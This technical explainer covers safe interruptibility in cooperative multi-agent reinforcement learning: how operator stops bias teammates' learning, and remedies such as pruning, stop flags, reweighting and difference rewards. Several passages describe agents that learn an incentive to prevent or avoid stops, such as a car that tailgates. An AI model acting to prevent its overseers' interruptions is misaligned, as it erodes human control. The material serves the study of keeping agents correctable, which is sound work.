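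The lemma requires that the decision to stop an agent be made before the agents choose their actions, as it is in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model. Some safety systems instead decide after inspecting the chosen actions. Suppose A can enter a corridor or wait, and B enters half the time. Waiting earns the team 1. If A enters, the team earns 2 if B waits and loses 10 if they collide, so without a safety system, entering is worth −4 on average. With a safety system that holds B back whenever both agents choose to enter, the pruned data includes A entering only on steps when B had chosen to wait, so A learns that entering is worth 2. If the designers later removed the safety system, A would enter every time and collide with B half the time.

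### Deleting episodes by their outcome

Deleting every episode that contains a stop can introduce a bias of its own. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which one agent chooses between two actions. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads by chance to either a good or a bad state and is worth γ/3 on average. With γ = 0.9, b is worth 0.45 and a is worth 0.30, so b is the better choice.

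Suppose a human always stops the agent when it reaches the bad state, and the training software then deletes the whole episode. In the remaining data, action a always leads to the good state, so it appears to be worth 2γ/3, or 0.60. The agent learns to prefer a, which makes it more likely to reach the bad state and be stopped.

Deleting only the step on which the stop occurred avoids this bias, because the move into the bad state happened before the stop and stays in the data. This works for Q-learning, which learns from one step at a time. The policy gradient method REINFORCE uses the total reward from the rest of the episode, so even if it skips the update for a stopped step, its updates for earlier steps still include any reward lost because of the stop. Deleting the whole episode would remove that loss but could bring back the bias.

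### The costs of pruning

If stops continue after training, pruning leaves the team with the wrong policy. In the joint job, A keeps working and the team earns an average of 0.8 per step, but it could earn 1 if A idled. If the team also lost 6 points whenever A worked alone, it would average 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −4 per step.

Zhao and colleagues want their teams to cope with crashes, so they do the opposite of pruning. They use a "coach", a program that sets how often agents crash during training. In the adaptive version, the coach raises the crash rate when the team is performing acceptably and lowers it when it isn't.

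Pruning also throws away a lot of data. If the operator stops each of five agents on 10% of steps, the team discards about 41% of all steps, so it needs about 1.7 million steps to get a million usable ones. With 50 agents, it would need about 194 million. The schedules that guarantee exploration make this worse, because θ has to rise towards 1. If all five agents can be stopped at every step and θ has reached 0.9, only one step in 100,000 is usable.

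One reviewer called the method "overly strong", and it does discard more steps than necessary. An agent could keep a step on which it was the only one stopped, because its own record already shows the executed action. With five agents, each would then keep 66% of steps instead of 59%, but the flag would have to identify who was stopped.

### Keeping the stopped steps

A learner can use the flag to keep two sets of values, Q(s, a, no stop) and Q(s, a, stop), instead of discarding stopped steps. In the joint job, A would learn that working is worth 4 when B is available and 0 when B is stopped, and that idling is worth 1 either way.

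How much this helps depends on when the flag arrives. If A receives it only after acting, A has to weight the two values by its estimate of the stop rate, and at a rate of 0.8 it idles. But A still receives the flag while idling, so it can detect a drop in the stop rate and start working again once the rate falls below 0.75. Without a flag, A learns nothing about B while idling, because idling always earns a reward of 1.

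If A receives the flag before it acts, it can work when B is available and idle when B isn't. The team then earns 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 per step, which is more than it would earn if A always worked or always idled.

| What A does with the stop flag | A's value for working | Team reward per step while stops continue | Team reward per step after stops end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0.8 | 1 | 1 until A relearns |
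| Prunes stopped steps | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Separate values, flag after acting | 4 or 0 | 1 | 4 once A's estimate of the stop rate falls |
| Separate values, flag before acting | 4 or 0 | 1.6 | 4 |

In a task with many steps, the designer must also choose which set of values to use for the next state. If every update uses the no-stop values, then Q(s, a, no stop) is exactly what pruning would produce, and Q(s, a, stop) is the value of an action when someone is stopped now but nobody is stopped later. If each update uses the set that matches the next flag, both sets depend on how often stops occur. The agent then learns the interrupted target and may have a reason to prevent stops, as Bob's car did by tailgating.

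A single flag doesn't distinguish between losing a vital teammate and an unimportant one, so the stop values are an average that changes if the operator starts stopping different agents. A separate flag for each agent would solve this, but the number of values could grow quickly, since five agents would have 32 combinations of flags.

The redesigned memories that reduced collisions for Conrad and colleagues' simulated aircraft relied on a flag that showed whether an override had replaced the previous action. The network processed this flag and the action the policy had proposed separately from the other observations. The standard network trained with the same kinds of overrides but had no flag. Without overrides, the flagged networks performed at least as well as the standard one.

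Discarding information worked less well. Hiding or freezing the aircraft's observations during an override did not reliably help, and clearing its memory when the policy regained control led to more collisions. These results suggest that stopped steps can contain information worth keeping, even when the policy should get no credit for them. But the aircraft had no teammates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a flag would help an agent interpret a shared reward.

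Operators sometimes announce a stop well in advance. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They would want the robot to prepare so that the stop disrupts its work as little as possible, and they think this may require a completely different solution. Pruning would hinder such preparation in a team, because teammates would never learn from the hour when the robot is off.

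### Limits of the guarantee

The 2017 theorems assume that every agent sees the full state, but the robots in the button task don't. If an operator holds robot B for the first three steps, B reaches its button on step 9 instead of step 6. Pruning removes only those first three steps. It keeps step 6, which has no flag, even though robot A receives −1 on that step instead of the usual 5. If A could see B's position, it would know that B still had three steps to go.

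The proofs also assume that each agent stores its values in a table, so that updating one value leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, each update can change many values. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that stops push agents into, and they suggest training it more often on data from periods without recent stops. Leike and colleagues showed with Rainbow that Q-learning can ignore an agent's own stops even with a neural network, but their experiment involved only one agent.

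On-policy methods, which include most policy gradient methods, fall outside the guarantee too. One NIPS reviewer thought this seemed like a major omission.

Even when both conditions hold, stops can influence which solution a team finds, because they affect how often agents visit each state and try each action. Suppose two joint-action learners earn a reward of 1 when both play 0 and 1.2 when both play 1. All values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If stops often force both agents to play 0, the agents might update the value of that joint action 20 times and the value of both playing 1 only twice. The values would then be 0.88 and 0.23, so the agents would prefer the worse option even though every update was correct.

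Joint-action learners will correct this if they keep exploring. Independent learners may not, because once one agent habitually plays 0, the other earns almost nothing by playing 1. Pruning would prevent the problem in this game, which has only one state. In larger tasks, even with pruning, stops can move a team into some states more often than others, and the agents may learn habits that suit those states.

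Pruning also requires a way to deliver the flag. Another reviewer pointed out that Adam's and Bob's cars might come from different manufacturers and be unable to exchange information unless a common standard required it.

In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) went on to study interference by an adversary as well as the operator. They found a trade-off between the probability that an agent eventually follows the optimal policy and the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation the adversary created.

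## What happens when the rate of stops changes during training?

If an operator stops agent B at a constant rate, its teammate A faces a task that differs from the original but doesn't change over time, so A can learn it. If the rate changes, the correct values also change, and A's estimates lag behind them.

Some training methods change the stop rate on purpose. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the stop rate to rise towards 1. Over the first two million of five million training steps, Conrad and colleagues raised the share of episodes containing an override from zero to a half.

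### The task a teammate faces

In state s, B follows the stop policy with probability θ I(s), where I is the initiation function, and its own policy otherwise. If P(b | s; θ) is the resulting probability that B executes action b, an independent learner A faces rewards and next states averaged over B's actions:

R(s, a; θ) = Σ_b P(b | s; θ) R(s, a, b)

P(s′ | s, a; θ) = Σ_b P(b | s; θ) P(s′ | s, a, b)

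Because B's behaviour is a mixture of two policies, A's environment is a mixture of two environments. If R₀ is A's expected reward when B follows its own policy and R₁ is the expected reward when B follows the stop policy, then

R(s, a; θ) = (1 − θ I(s)) R₀(s, a) + θ I(s) R₁(s, a)

In the joint job, working is worth 4(1 − θ) to A, and idling is worth 1 at every stop rate.

As long as θ and B's policy stay fixed, Q-learning with enough exploration converges to the interrupted target for that rate. This assumes A can see everything that determines whether B is stopped. If a stop lasts ten steps and A can't tell that it has begun, B's next action depends on something missing from A's state, and the formulas no longer describe a single task. Adding B's status to A's state would fix this.

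### Two causes of change

B's behaviour can change because the stop rate changes or because B is learning, and A can't tell which from its rewards. In the formula, a new stop rate changes the weights on R₀ and R₁, while B's learning changes R₀ itself. Since R₀ has a weight of 1 − θ I(s), B's learning affects A less the more often the operator stops B.

B's learning also responds to what A does, while a stop rate on a fixed schedule does not. *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning* (Walton, 2020) gives conditions for Q-learning to keep up with a changing environment, but the difference matters here because the theorem assumes that the changes don't depend on the learner's behaviour. Suppose the learning rate shrinks like 1/tˣ, the change in the environment per step shrinks like 1/tʸ, and the frequency of the rarest state and action shrinks like 1/tᶻ. The estimates keep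 up if y > x + z and x > 3z.

One of El Mhamdi and colleagues' schedules, θ = 1 − c′ / log t, passes this test. It changes by about c′ / (t (log t)²) per step, so y is 1. Exploration declines more slowly than any power of t, so z can be arbitrarily small, and any x between 0 and 1 works. A can therefore keep up with the rising stop rate, provided B's policy is fixed. The theorem doesn't apply if B is learning from A at the same time.

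Even small outside changes can disrupt a team's training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model adjusted an extra reward while a team was training. Training failed although the extra reward was only about 5% as large as the main one. The paper attributes the failure to the changes in the extra reward rather than its size.

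### How far the values can move

Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, prove limits on how much optimal Q-values can differ between two similar tasks. A's expected rewards and transition probabilities change in proportion to θ, so their results give a limit for a change in stop rate from θ to θ′:

|Q(s, a; θ′) − Q(s, a; θ)| ≤ |θ′ − θ| [ L / (1 − γ) + γ M D / (1 − γ)² ]

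Here L is the most that stopping B can change A's expected reward on one step, and M is the largest possible absolute reward. D is the most that stopping B can change the probabilities of the team's next state, measured as the sum of the absolute changes over all next states, which is at most 2.

The joint job has no next state, so the discount factor γ is 0, and changing the stop rate from θ to θ′ can change the value of working by at most 4 |θ′ − θ|. A jump in the stop rate from 0 to 0.8 lowers that value by 3.2, which is exactly the limit.

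In longer tasks the limit is much looser. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 4, and L and D at their maximum, a change of 0.001 in the stop rate can move a value by at most 0.76. For a change of 0.1 the limit is 76, which is useless because no value in this task can exceed 40.

A's preferred action cannot change if its lead over the next best action is more than twice the limit. In *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) identify near-ties between actions as the cases where a small drift can change which action is preferred. They built a learner that adjusts its step sizes when it detects near-ties or accelerating change. It tracked changing tasks better than learners with fixed settings, especially when the tasks changed back and forth.

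Csáji and Monostori also cover a rate that keeps changing within a range. If the correct values always stay within a distance d of some base values, Q-learning with suitably decreasing learning rates ends up within 4d / (1 − γ) of the base values. Suppose the stop rate in the joint job varies between 0.3 and 0.5. Working is worth 2.4 at the midpoint and always stays within 0.4 of that, so A's estimate is guaranteed to end up within 1.6 of 2.4. The guarantee allows an estimate as low as 0.8, which is below the value of idling, but in this simple task the estimate would end up between 2 and 2.8.

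### The lag after a jump

Suppose A has learned that working is worth 4, and the stop rate then jumps from 0 to 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap on average, so after n updates the expected estimate is

0.8 + 3.2 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 1.01 after 26 updates and 0.99 after 27, when A starts to prefer idling. In any one run, A may switch earlier or later, because each reward is either 4 or 0. If B were stopped every time, A would switch after 14 updates.

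A responds faster to a larger jump. If the stop rate instead jumped only to 0.76, just past the flip point of 0.75, A would need 42 updates to switch. The delay is also shorter when the rate changes gradually. If the rate rises by 0.001 per update, A's estimate trails the correct value by 0.04, and A switches about 10 updates late.

A learning rate of 0.01 would increase the 27 updates to 276. Learning rates that keep shrinking, which convergence proofs usually require, make A adapt even more slowly. If A averages all the rewards it has received for working, and has worked 1,000 times before the jump, it needs more than 15,000 further attempts before it prefers to idle. A designer who expects the stop rate to change would therefore keep the learning rate constant and accept noisier estimates.

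### Recovery depends on exploration

Suppose the stops end for good just after A switches to idling. Working is worth 4 again, but A's estimate is still 0.99, and A updates that estimate only when it works. If A always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it idles forever.

A single attempt at working corrects this, because it earns 4 and raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.29, so A goes back to work. If A explores on 10% of steps, choosing between its two actions at random, it tries working once every 20 steps on average. With exploration on 0.1% of steps, the average wait is 2,000 steps. Designers usually reduce exploration over time, so a burst of stops late in training can do longer-lasting damage than the same burst at the start.

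The team also loses more reward from the delay in recovering than from the delay in adapting. The team lost about 0.2 per step during the 27 updates before A switched to idling, or 5.4 in total. After that, it loses 3 per step until A tries working again, or nearly 60 over a typical wait at the higher exploration rate.

If B has also stopped working, A's first attempt earns no reward. But that zero reward also lowers B's estimate of the value of idling, so B may start working again.

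While stops continue at a rate of 0.8, exploration can make A switch back and forth. B is working in one attempt out of five, and a success raises A's estimate of the value of working from 0.8 to 1.12. A then prefers working until a run of failures pushes the estimate back below 1.

### Stale experience

Most deep Q-learning systems use experience replay, storing past steps in a buffer and training on random samples from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this reuses data and avoids training on long runs of similar steps. After the stop rate changes, the buffer still contains steps collected at the old rate.

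Suppose A's buffer holds its last 10,000 steps, all spent on the joint job without stops. The stop rate then jumps to 0.8. When a share f of the buffer comes from after the jump, the buffer's average reward for working is 4 − 3.2f, which falls below 1 only when f exceeds 93.75%. A learner that fits its buffer perfectly would keep working for 9,375 steps after the jump, compared with 27 updates without replay.

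The stored rewards are still accurate records of what the two agents did, and only the mix of B's actions is out of date. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation* describes a harder case, in which the reward formula has changed and the buffer lacks the information to recalculate old rewards. With stops, it is enough to store B's executed action or a stop flag with each step.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem when teammates' learning caused it. They trained teams of three or five soldiers in the video game StarCraft, each controlled by its own Q-learning network. Ordinary replay worked better than no replay in every case, even though the buffer mixed data from many versions of the teammates.

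Later experiments also found that old data can harm learning. In *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024), larger buffers led agents to worse joint behaviour in a simple coordination game. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), using data from earlier training rounds lowered the performance of teams of language models on two benchmarks, CoopHE and BFCL, but made little difference on a third, TLDR. Mixing data from several stages of training generally helped, so older data can be useful for its variety.

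Some systems use prioritised replay, which repeats surprising steps more often. This is risky when stops are involved. Once a learner has adapted to a change in its environment, its old data looks surprising, so prioritised replay keeps returning to it. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, changed the friction and joint damping of simulated robots halfway through training. After a severe change, a running robot trained with prioritised replay scored 5,204 on average. A version that detected the change and favoured the old steps least affected by it scored 9,856. With no change, the two methods scored about the same.

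Prioritised replay can also distort values when the stop rate is constant. If the operator stops B on 10% of steps in the joint job, working is worth 3.6. A learner that samples steps in proportion to their error, without correcting for the uneven sampling, settles on 3, as if the stop rate were 25%. Shi and colleagues use a form of prioritised replay to help the team learn from faults, which are rare in their training data.

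### Importance weights and fingerprints

Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, importance weighting, multiplies each stored step's effect on training by

(probability of the teammates' actions now) / (probability of those actions when the step was stored)

In the joint job, B worked on every step stored before the jump but now works only 20% of the time, so each old step gets a weight of 0.2. With this weighting, A switches to idling after 7,500 steps instead of 9,375. The improvement is modest because the old data contains no steps on which B was stopped, and reweighting cannot add any. If the old data had come from a stop rate of 0.1, weights of about 0.22 for steps with B working and 8 for steps with B stopped would correct the average immediately.

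The second remedy adds the training iteration and current exploration rate to each agent's input as a "fingerprint", so the network can learn different values for different stages of training. In the StarCraft experiments, fingerprints greatly improved networks without memory, while importance weights helped only slightly. As exploration declined, most of the importance weights became tiny and a few experiences dominated. Combining the two methods brought no extra benefit.

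The obvious fingerprint for stops is the stop rate. In the joint job, a network would only have to learn the straight line 4(1 − θ). If it had trained on a range of rates, it could switch to idling as soon as the rate input passed 0.75, without any new experience. The training iteration is a poor substitute when an operator changes the rate unexpectedly, because it doesn't show the new rate.

### Reweighting to a world without stops

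A designer who wants the uninterrupted target can use the same weights to ask what the data would look like at a stop rate of 0. If each step has a stop flag, the weights are

- 0 for a step on which B was stopped
- 1 / (1 − θ I(s)) for any other step

For a given state and stop rate, all the remaining steps have the same weight, so their weighted average equals their ordinary average, and reweighting gives the same values as pruning. If the rate changed during data collection, the weights differ between periods, but this affects only how much each period counts. The remaining steps in each period already have the correct outcomes, as long as B's own policy hasn't changed.

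When a stop is always possible and θ is the stop rate, the weights have a variance of θ / (1 − θ), which is 4 at θ = 0.8 and 99 at θ = 0.99. When m agents are stopped independently, each at rate θ, the variance is 1 / (1 − θ)ᵐ − 1. Pruning avoids the very large updates because it drops the common factor, but it leaves the same few steps to learn from.

Limiting the weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. Foerster and colleagues kept theirs between 0.01 and 2. With those limits, the joint job's stopped steps would count slightly instead of not at all. A would value working at 3.92 when the stop rate is 0.8, at 2.68 when it is 0.99 and at 0.67 when it is 0.999. In the last case A would idle, even though the weights were meant to make it ignore stops.

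Weights can also work without a flag if the designer knows B's policy, the stop rate and B's executed action. Suppose B chooses to stay put 10% of the time, and each step has a 0.5 probability of a stop, which forces B to stay. B then stays on 55% of steps. Those steps get a weight of 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.18, which is above zero because B chose to stay on some of them. Steps on which B moved get a weight of 2.

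### After control returns

A stop can also affect behaviour after it ends without changing any learned values, through a network's running memory of recent observations.

Conrad and colleagues measured this with a simulated aircraft that had to reach a destination among ten moving intruders. They ran pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and random events, but in one flight of each pair a supervisor took over for 10 or 20 steps (1 or 2 seconds). They ran 500 pairs for each combination of supervisor, override starting time and duration. They excluded pairs in which an aircraft crashed during the override or within 15 steps after it, so that they would not attribute the supervisor's mistakes to the policy.

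One test separated the effect of memory from that of position by copying the interrupted aircraft's memory into its undisturbed twin at the moment control returned. The twin's position and current observation stayed the same, but its collision rate rose by 4.6%. The override had also moved the interrupted aircraft off its path, so memory was only part of the problem. The two effects can reinforce each other because altered memory leads to different commands, which lead to different observations, which alter the memory again.

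One long override did more harm than several short ones. The researchers compared each overridden flight with an undisturbed twin and counted the pairs in which only the overridden flight failed. This happened in about 30% of pairs with four 5-step overrides, 37% with two 10-step overrides and 48% with a single 20-step override. With three 10-step overrides, it happened in about 35% of pairs, even though the overrides totaled 30 steps.

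The best of the flag-equipped networks cut collisions by 74%, from 15% of pairs to 4%. All three of these networks also reduced the share of pairs in which a flight failed but its twin succeeded, from 23% to between 7% and 14%. In the 40 flights per network where a human operator took over instead, such failures fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. The simulation was two-dimensional, and the researchers say more training runs would make the results more reliable.

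These experiments involved a single aircraft, so they show only what happens to the agent that was overridden. A teammate's memory could plausibly cause similar trouble. Foerster and colleagues could estimate the exploration rate from their networks' memory even though the rate wasn't among the inputs, which suggests that such memory reflects how teammates are behaving. If robot B is switched off for a while in the button task and then restarts, robot A's memory may still indicate that B is off, and A may set off for a button that B is about to reach.

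The effect on a teammate might be weaker, because A chooses all its own actions and its memory contains no manoeuvres imposed by a supervisor. Pruning would not prevent the effect, however, because A still observes its idle partner during the stop, even if it never trains on those steps.

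## Do difference rewards isolate the effect of a stop?

A difference reward compares what a team earned with what it would have earned if one agent had acted differently. This removes the effect of a teammate's stop from an agent's feedback when the two agents' contributions simply add up, but the stop still affects the feedback when one agent's work depends on the other's. A difference reward can also hide the fact that the agent's own action caused the stop.

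David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described the idea in 1999, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, as the "wonderful life" reward. For agent i, the usual formula is

Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, ⟨**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ⟩)

where **a**₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, often "do nothing". Both terms use the actions that the other agents executed. If an operator stopped B, then B also does nothing in the second term.

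The second term doesn't contain agent i's own action, so the agent can't change it. If a different action raises the agent's difference reward by 2, it must also raise the team reward by 2. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call such a reward "factored", meaning that when two joint actions differ only in what one agent does, that agent's reward ranks them in the same order as the team reward does. The shared reward is trivially factored too, but in a large team each agent's effect on it is hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

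The aristocrat utility avoids picking a default by averaging over the agent's own policy:

Uᵢ = R(s, **a**) − Σ_c πᵢ(c | s) R(s, ⟨**a**₋ᵢ, c⟩)

Suppose A's work adds 2 to the team reward and A works half the time. Working then scores 1 and idling scores −1, so the gap between them is still 2.

Tumer and Wolpert show in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the best signal-to-noise ratio of any reward of this kind. In their test, each of 100 agents decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the team aimed to choose devices whose errors cancelled out. Agents that used the aristocrat utility did best, while agents that learned from the shared reward struggled. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat a greedy search by a factor of up to twenty.

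### The three examples

When idling is the default action, A's difference reward for idling is always 0. Its difference reward for working is R(1, b) − R(0, b), where b is the action B executed.

| Example | Working, B active | Working, B stopped | Average for working | Gap under the shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Triggered stop | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Joint job | 3 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

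In the separate jobs, A's work raises the team's reward from 3 to 5 if B is active and from 0 to 2 if B is stopped. A's credit is 2 either way, so stopping B doesn't change A's feedback. The same is true in the triggered stop, where A's work makes the operator stop B 80% of the time.

In the joint job, A's work is worth 3 more than idling when B works and 1 less when the operator has stopped B. At a stop rate of 0.8, the average difference is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2, so A still learns to idle. This happens whenever the stop rate exceeds 0.75, the same threshold as with the shared reward.

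To get the uninterrupted target in the joint job, a designer could use B's chosen action instead of its executed action in both terms of the difference reward. B always chose to work, so A's credit for working would be 4 − 1 = 3 on every step. This requires a record of B's choices and a formula for the reward, because the team did not earn the 4 on stopped steps.

### Why a random stop leaves the preference unchanged

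Let K(s, b) be the subtracted term, which depends on the state and on B's executed action. If the stop doesn't depend on A's action, the subtraction contributes this to A's expected policy gradient update in state s:

−Σ_b P(b | s) K(s, b) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

The inner sum is 0 because A's action probabilities always sum to 1, which is also why adding a constant to every return changes nothing on average. The whole expression is therefore 0 whatever K is, so the subtraction changes individual updates but not their average.

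*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measures credit by removing one language-model agent from a team. It imposes the same condition, that the comparison case must not depend on the action the removed agent took.

A difference reward can reduce the noise from random stops. In the separate jobs at a stop rate of 0.4, the shared reward for a given action has a variance of 2.16, and the difference reward has none. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports an early experiment consistent with this. Over 50 runs, agents reached the best possible team reward with both the shared reward and a difference reward, but much sooner with the difference reward.

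In the joint job, a difference reward with idling as the default removes no noise. Working earns 3 or −1 instead of 4 or 0, and the standard deviation stays at 1.6. With the aristocrat utility and a policy that works half the time, working earns 1.5 or −0.5, which halves the standard deviation to 0.8. But idling becomes noisier, because it used to earn the same reward every time and now earns −1.5 when B works and 0.5 when B is stopped.

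Random events must also be the same in both terms. Suppose a designer computes the second term by rerunning a simulator that makes a new random decision about whether to stop B. In the separate jobs, the variance would then be 4.32, twice that of the shared reward. On 24% of steps, B would be stopped in the real run but not in the simulated one, and A's work would appear to lower the team's reward by 1 point.

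*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) measured this effect with simulated fires. When the two runs of a step used separate random draws for the fire's spread, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger than with shared draws. About 47% of the difference rewards were negative, although firefighting can never make a fire worse in this simulator.

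### When an agent's action triggers the stop

The guarantee that a higher difference reward means a higher team reward assumes that A can change its action without changing B's. In the triggered stop, A can't do that. If A switches from idling to working, its difference reward rises from 0 to 2, but the team's average reward falls from 3 to 2.6.

The proof fails at the same point because B's executed action now has probability P(b | s, a), which depends on A's action. The sum over A's actions therefore no longer cancels. The subtracted term averages 3 when A idles and 0.6 when A works, so subtracting it changes the gap between working and idling from −0.4 to 2.

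This is the right result for the uninterrupted target, but the wrong one if the operator will go on stopping B.

A designer who wants the interrupted target can apply the trigger again in the second term. If A had idled, the operator would not have stopped B and the team would have earned 3. A's credit for working is therefore 2 − 3 = −1 when B is stopped and 5 − 3 = 2 when it isn't, which averages −0.4. Reapplying the trigger is practical if it is a program, such as a shield that checks actions for safety, but harder if it is a person's judgement.

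Moghaddasi's wildfire benchmark includes both random and triggered stops. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid. Aircraft cannot drop water during random no-fly periods. They also cannot drop it when a ground unit is within one cell, so a crew can stop an aircraft by moving too close.

To train the agents, Moghaddasi replayed each step without one agent's firefighting and used the extra burning as that agent's credit. The replay kept everything else fixed, including which drops the rules had blocked, so a crew lost no credit for causing an aircraft's drop to be blocked. To evaluate other methods, Moghaddasi replayed episodes to the end and reapplied the rules, so a blocked drop did count against the crew that caused it.

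Difference rewards worked well in training. The benchmark scores each team by how long the cells of the map burned, so lower is better. The score was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards, and it was lower with difference rewards in all eight pairs of training runs. With a simpler reward, which counted the cells an agent treated on or near the fire, the score was 24.7%. Moghaddasi did not vary the no-fly periods or the spacing rule, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement with difference rewards came from removing the effects of stops.

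### Effects that arrive later

Most tasks last more than one step, and a common approach is to compute a difference reward at each step and add them up. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, did this in a method called Dr.Reinforce. It is the REINFORCE policy gradient method with the return replaced by

ΔGᵢ = Dᵢ,₀ + γ Dᵢ,₁ + γ² Dᵢ,₂ + …

where each D is an aristocrat utility.

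Difference rewards can remove a lot of misplaced blame. In the button task, robot A's four-step walk to its button was followed by a total reward of 6 if robot B was working and −14 if B was off. With standing still as the default, A's difference reward is 0 on the first three steps and 5 − (−1) = 6 when it touches the button. If A then waits, its difference reward is 0 on every later step, so its total is 6 whether B is working or off. If B is off, A can earn another 6 by walking on to B's button.

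Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that their subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. The argument holds for the current step's reward but not for later steps, because A's current action can change the states in which the later subtractions are made.

Suppose A can open a gate on the first step, which earns nothing. B then walks through it on the second step and earns the team 3. A's difference reward on the first step is 0 whether or not it opens the gate. On the second step the gate is open, so A's current action doesn't change the team's reward and A gets 0 again. A therefore never learns to open the gate, even though opening it lets the team earn 3.

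In the journal version of *Difference rewards policy gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022) show that the subtraction can bias learning when agents have only a partial view, because each agent's later choices depend on a history that includes its earlier actions. This is only part of the problem, since the subtraction goes wrong in the gate example even if both agents see everything.

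A stop can also affect A's difference rewards through later states. Suppose B's work produces a part that A assembles on the next step for 3 points, instead of earning the 3 points immediately. As before, A's work on the first step adds 2 points but makes the operator stop B with probability 0.8. If A works, its difference rewards are 2 on the first step and an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on the second. If A idles, they are 0 and 3. The totals are 2.6 for working and 3 for idling, the same as A's values under the shared reward in the original example, so A again learns to idle.

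Bob's self-driving car could learn to tailgate for the same reason. When Adam brakes, most of Bob's delay comes on later steps, while Adam's car is still in the way.

One way to keep the proof valid is to subtract only the current step's default reward from the ordinary return. A would then get full credit for opening the gate, but the return would still include the noise from rewards on later steps. In the journal version, Castellini and colleagues suggest another solution, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the team reward at each step, where φ(s) could be the reward the team would get in state s without agent i. If φ is 0 at the end of the episode, these additions cancel over the whole episode except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

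In *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer combined counterfactual rewards with credit assignment over time. Their method did significantly better than Q-learning with single-step counterfactual rewards on a traffic problem, and it improved on existing methods by up to a factor of ten in a grid world.

In two experiments, agents behaved as the gate example would predict. Castellini and colleagues tested their method on every map in a StarCraft II benchmark, with ten runs per map. It almost never did worse than the alternatives, but it failed on a map called so_many_baneling. They suspect that it led each agent to take the most rewarding action at every step, such as hitting an enemy in range, which was a losing strategy on that map.

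In the wildfire benchmark, crews can clear a strip of ground to block the fire's path or put water directly on burning cells. Moghaddasi's difference rewards cover a single step, so crews get no credit for the spread that a cleared strip prevents later. On a fire selected in advance for inspection, the crews trained with these rewards favoured putting water on the fire immediately. They still did better than the crews trained with the shared reward, who let that fire burn until the episode ended.

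### Choosing the default action

Tumer and Wolpert note that a difference reward is factored whatever default the designer picks. So for random stops within a single step, the default can't change which action A prefers on average. It does affect the noise, and it determines which actions let A learn anything about B.

If idling is the default, A's difference reward for idling is always 0, so an idle A can't find out that the stops have ended. If working is the default instead, working always scores 0, and idling scores 1 when B is stopped and −3 when B works. At a stop rate of 0.8, idling averages 0.2. If the stops then end and A's learning rate is 0.1, one more step of idling lowers its estimate to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.12. This is below the 0 for working, so A goes back to work without exploring.

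The drawback is that A now learns nothing about B while working. If the stops resume, A won't detect them until it idles. The aristocrat utility gives feedback on both actions, but if A almost never works, idling scores close to 0 and the feedback is weak.

In *CLEAN Rewards to Improve Coordination by Removing Exploratory Action Noise*, HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues have each agent always take the action it currently estimates is best. The agent explores other actions only by calculating what they would have earned, using a formula for the team's score. An idle A could learn that working would have earned 3 more when B was active and 1 less when B was stopped. In two test tasks, these rewards outperformed both shared and difference rewards. They remove the noise of teammates' exploration, but a stop is imposed from outside and would still affect the calculation.

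In some tasks, the choice of default action hardly changes the credit an agent gets. Moghaddasi compared three versions in 256 cases: removing only the agent's firefighting, replacing its whole action with the same move and no firefighting, and making it stay where it was. All three gave identical credit, because moving doesn't affect the fire within a single step.

Choosing a default action is harder when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because a designer can't list and average all the alternatives. In *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, Huang (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, so it changes as the agent's behaviour changes. The method, SAFE, compares estimates of long-term value instead of single-step rewards.

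Huang tested SAFE on simulated cars that drive close together and have to avoid oncoming vehicles. Collision rates rose from 2.9% with two cars to 9.1% with seven. With three cars, the rate was 6.7%, compared with 75.9% for QMIX. This comparison overstates SAFE's advantage, because QMIX had to choose among five coarse manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, while SAFE controlled the steering angle directly.

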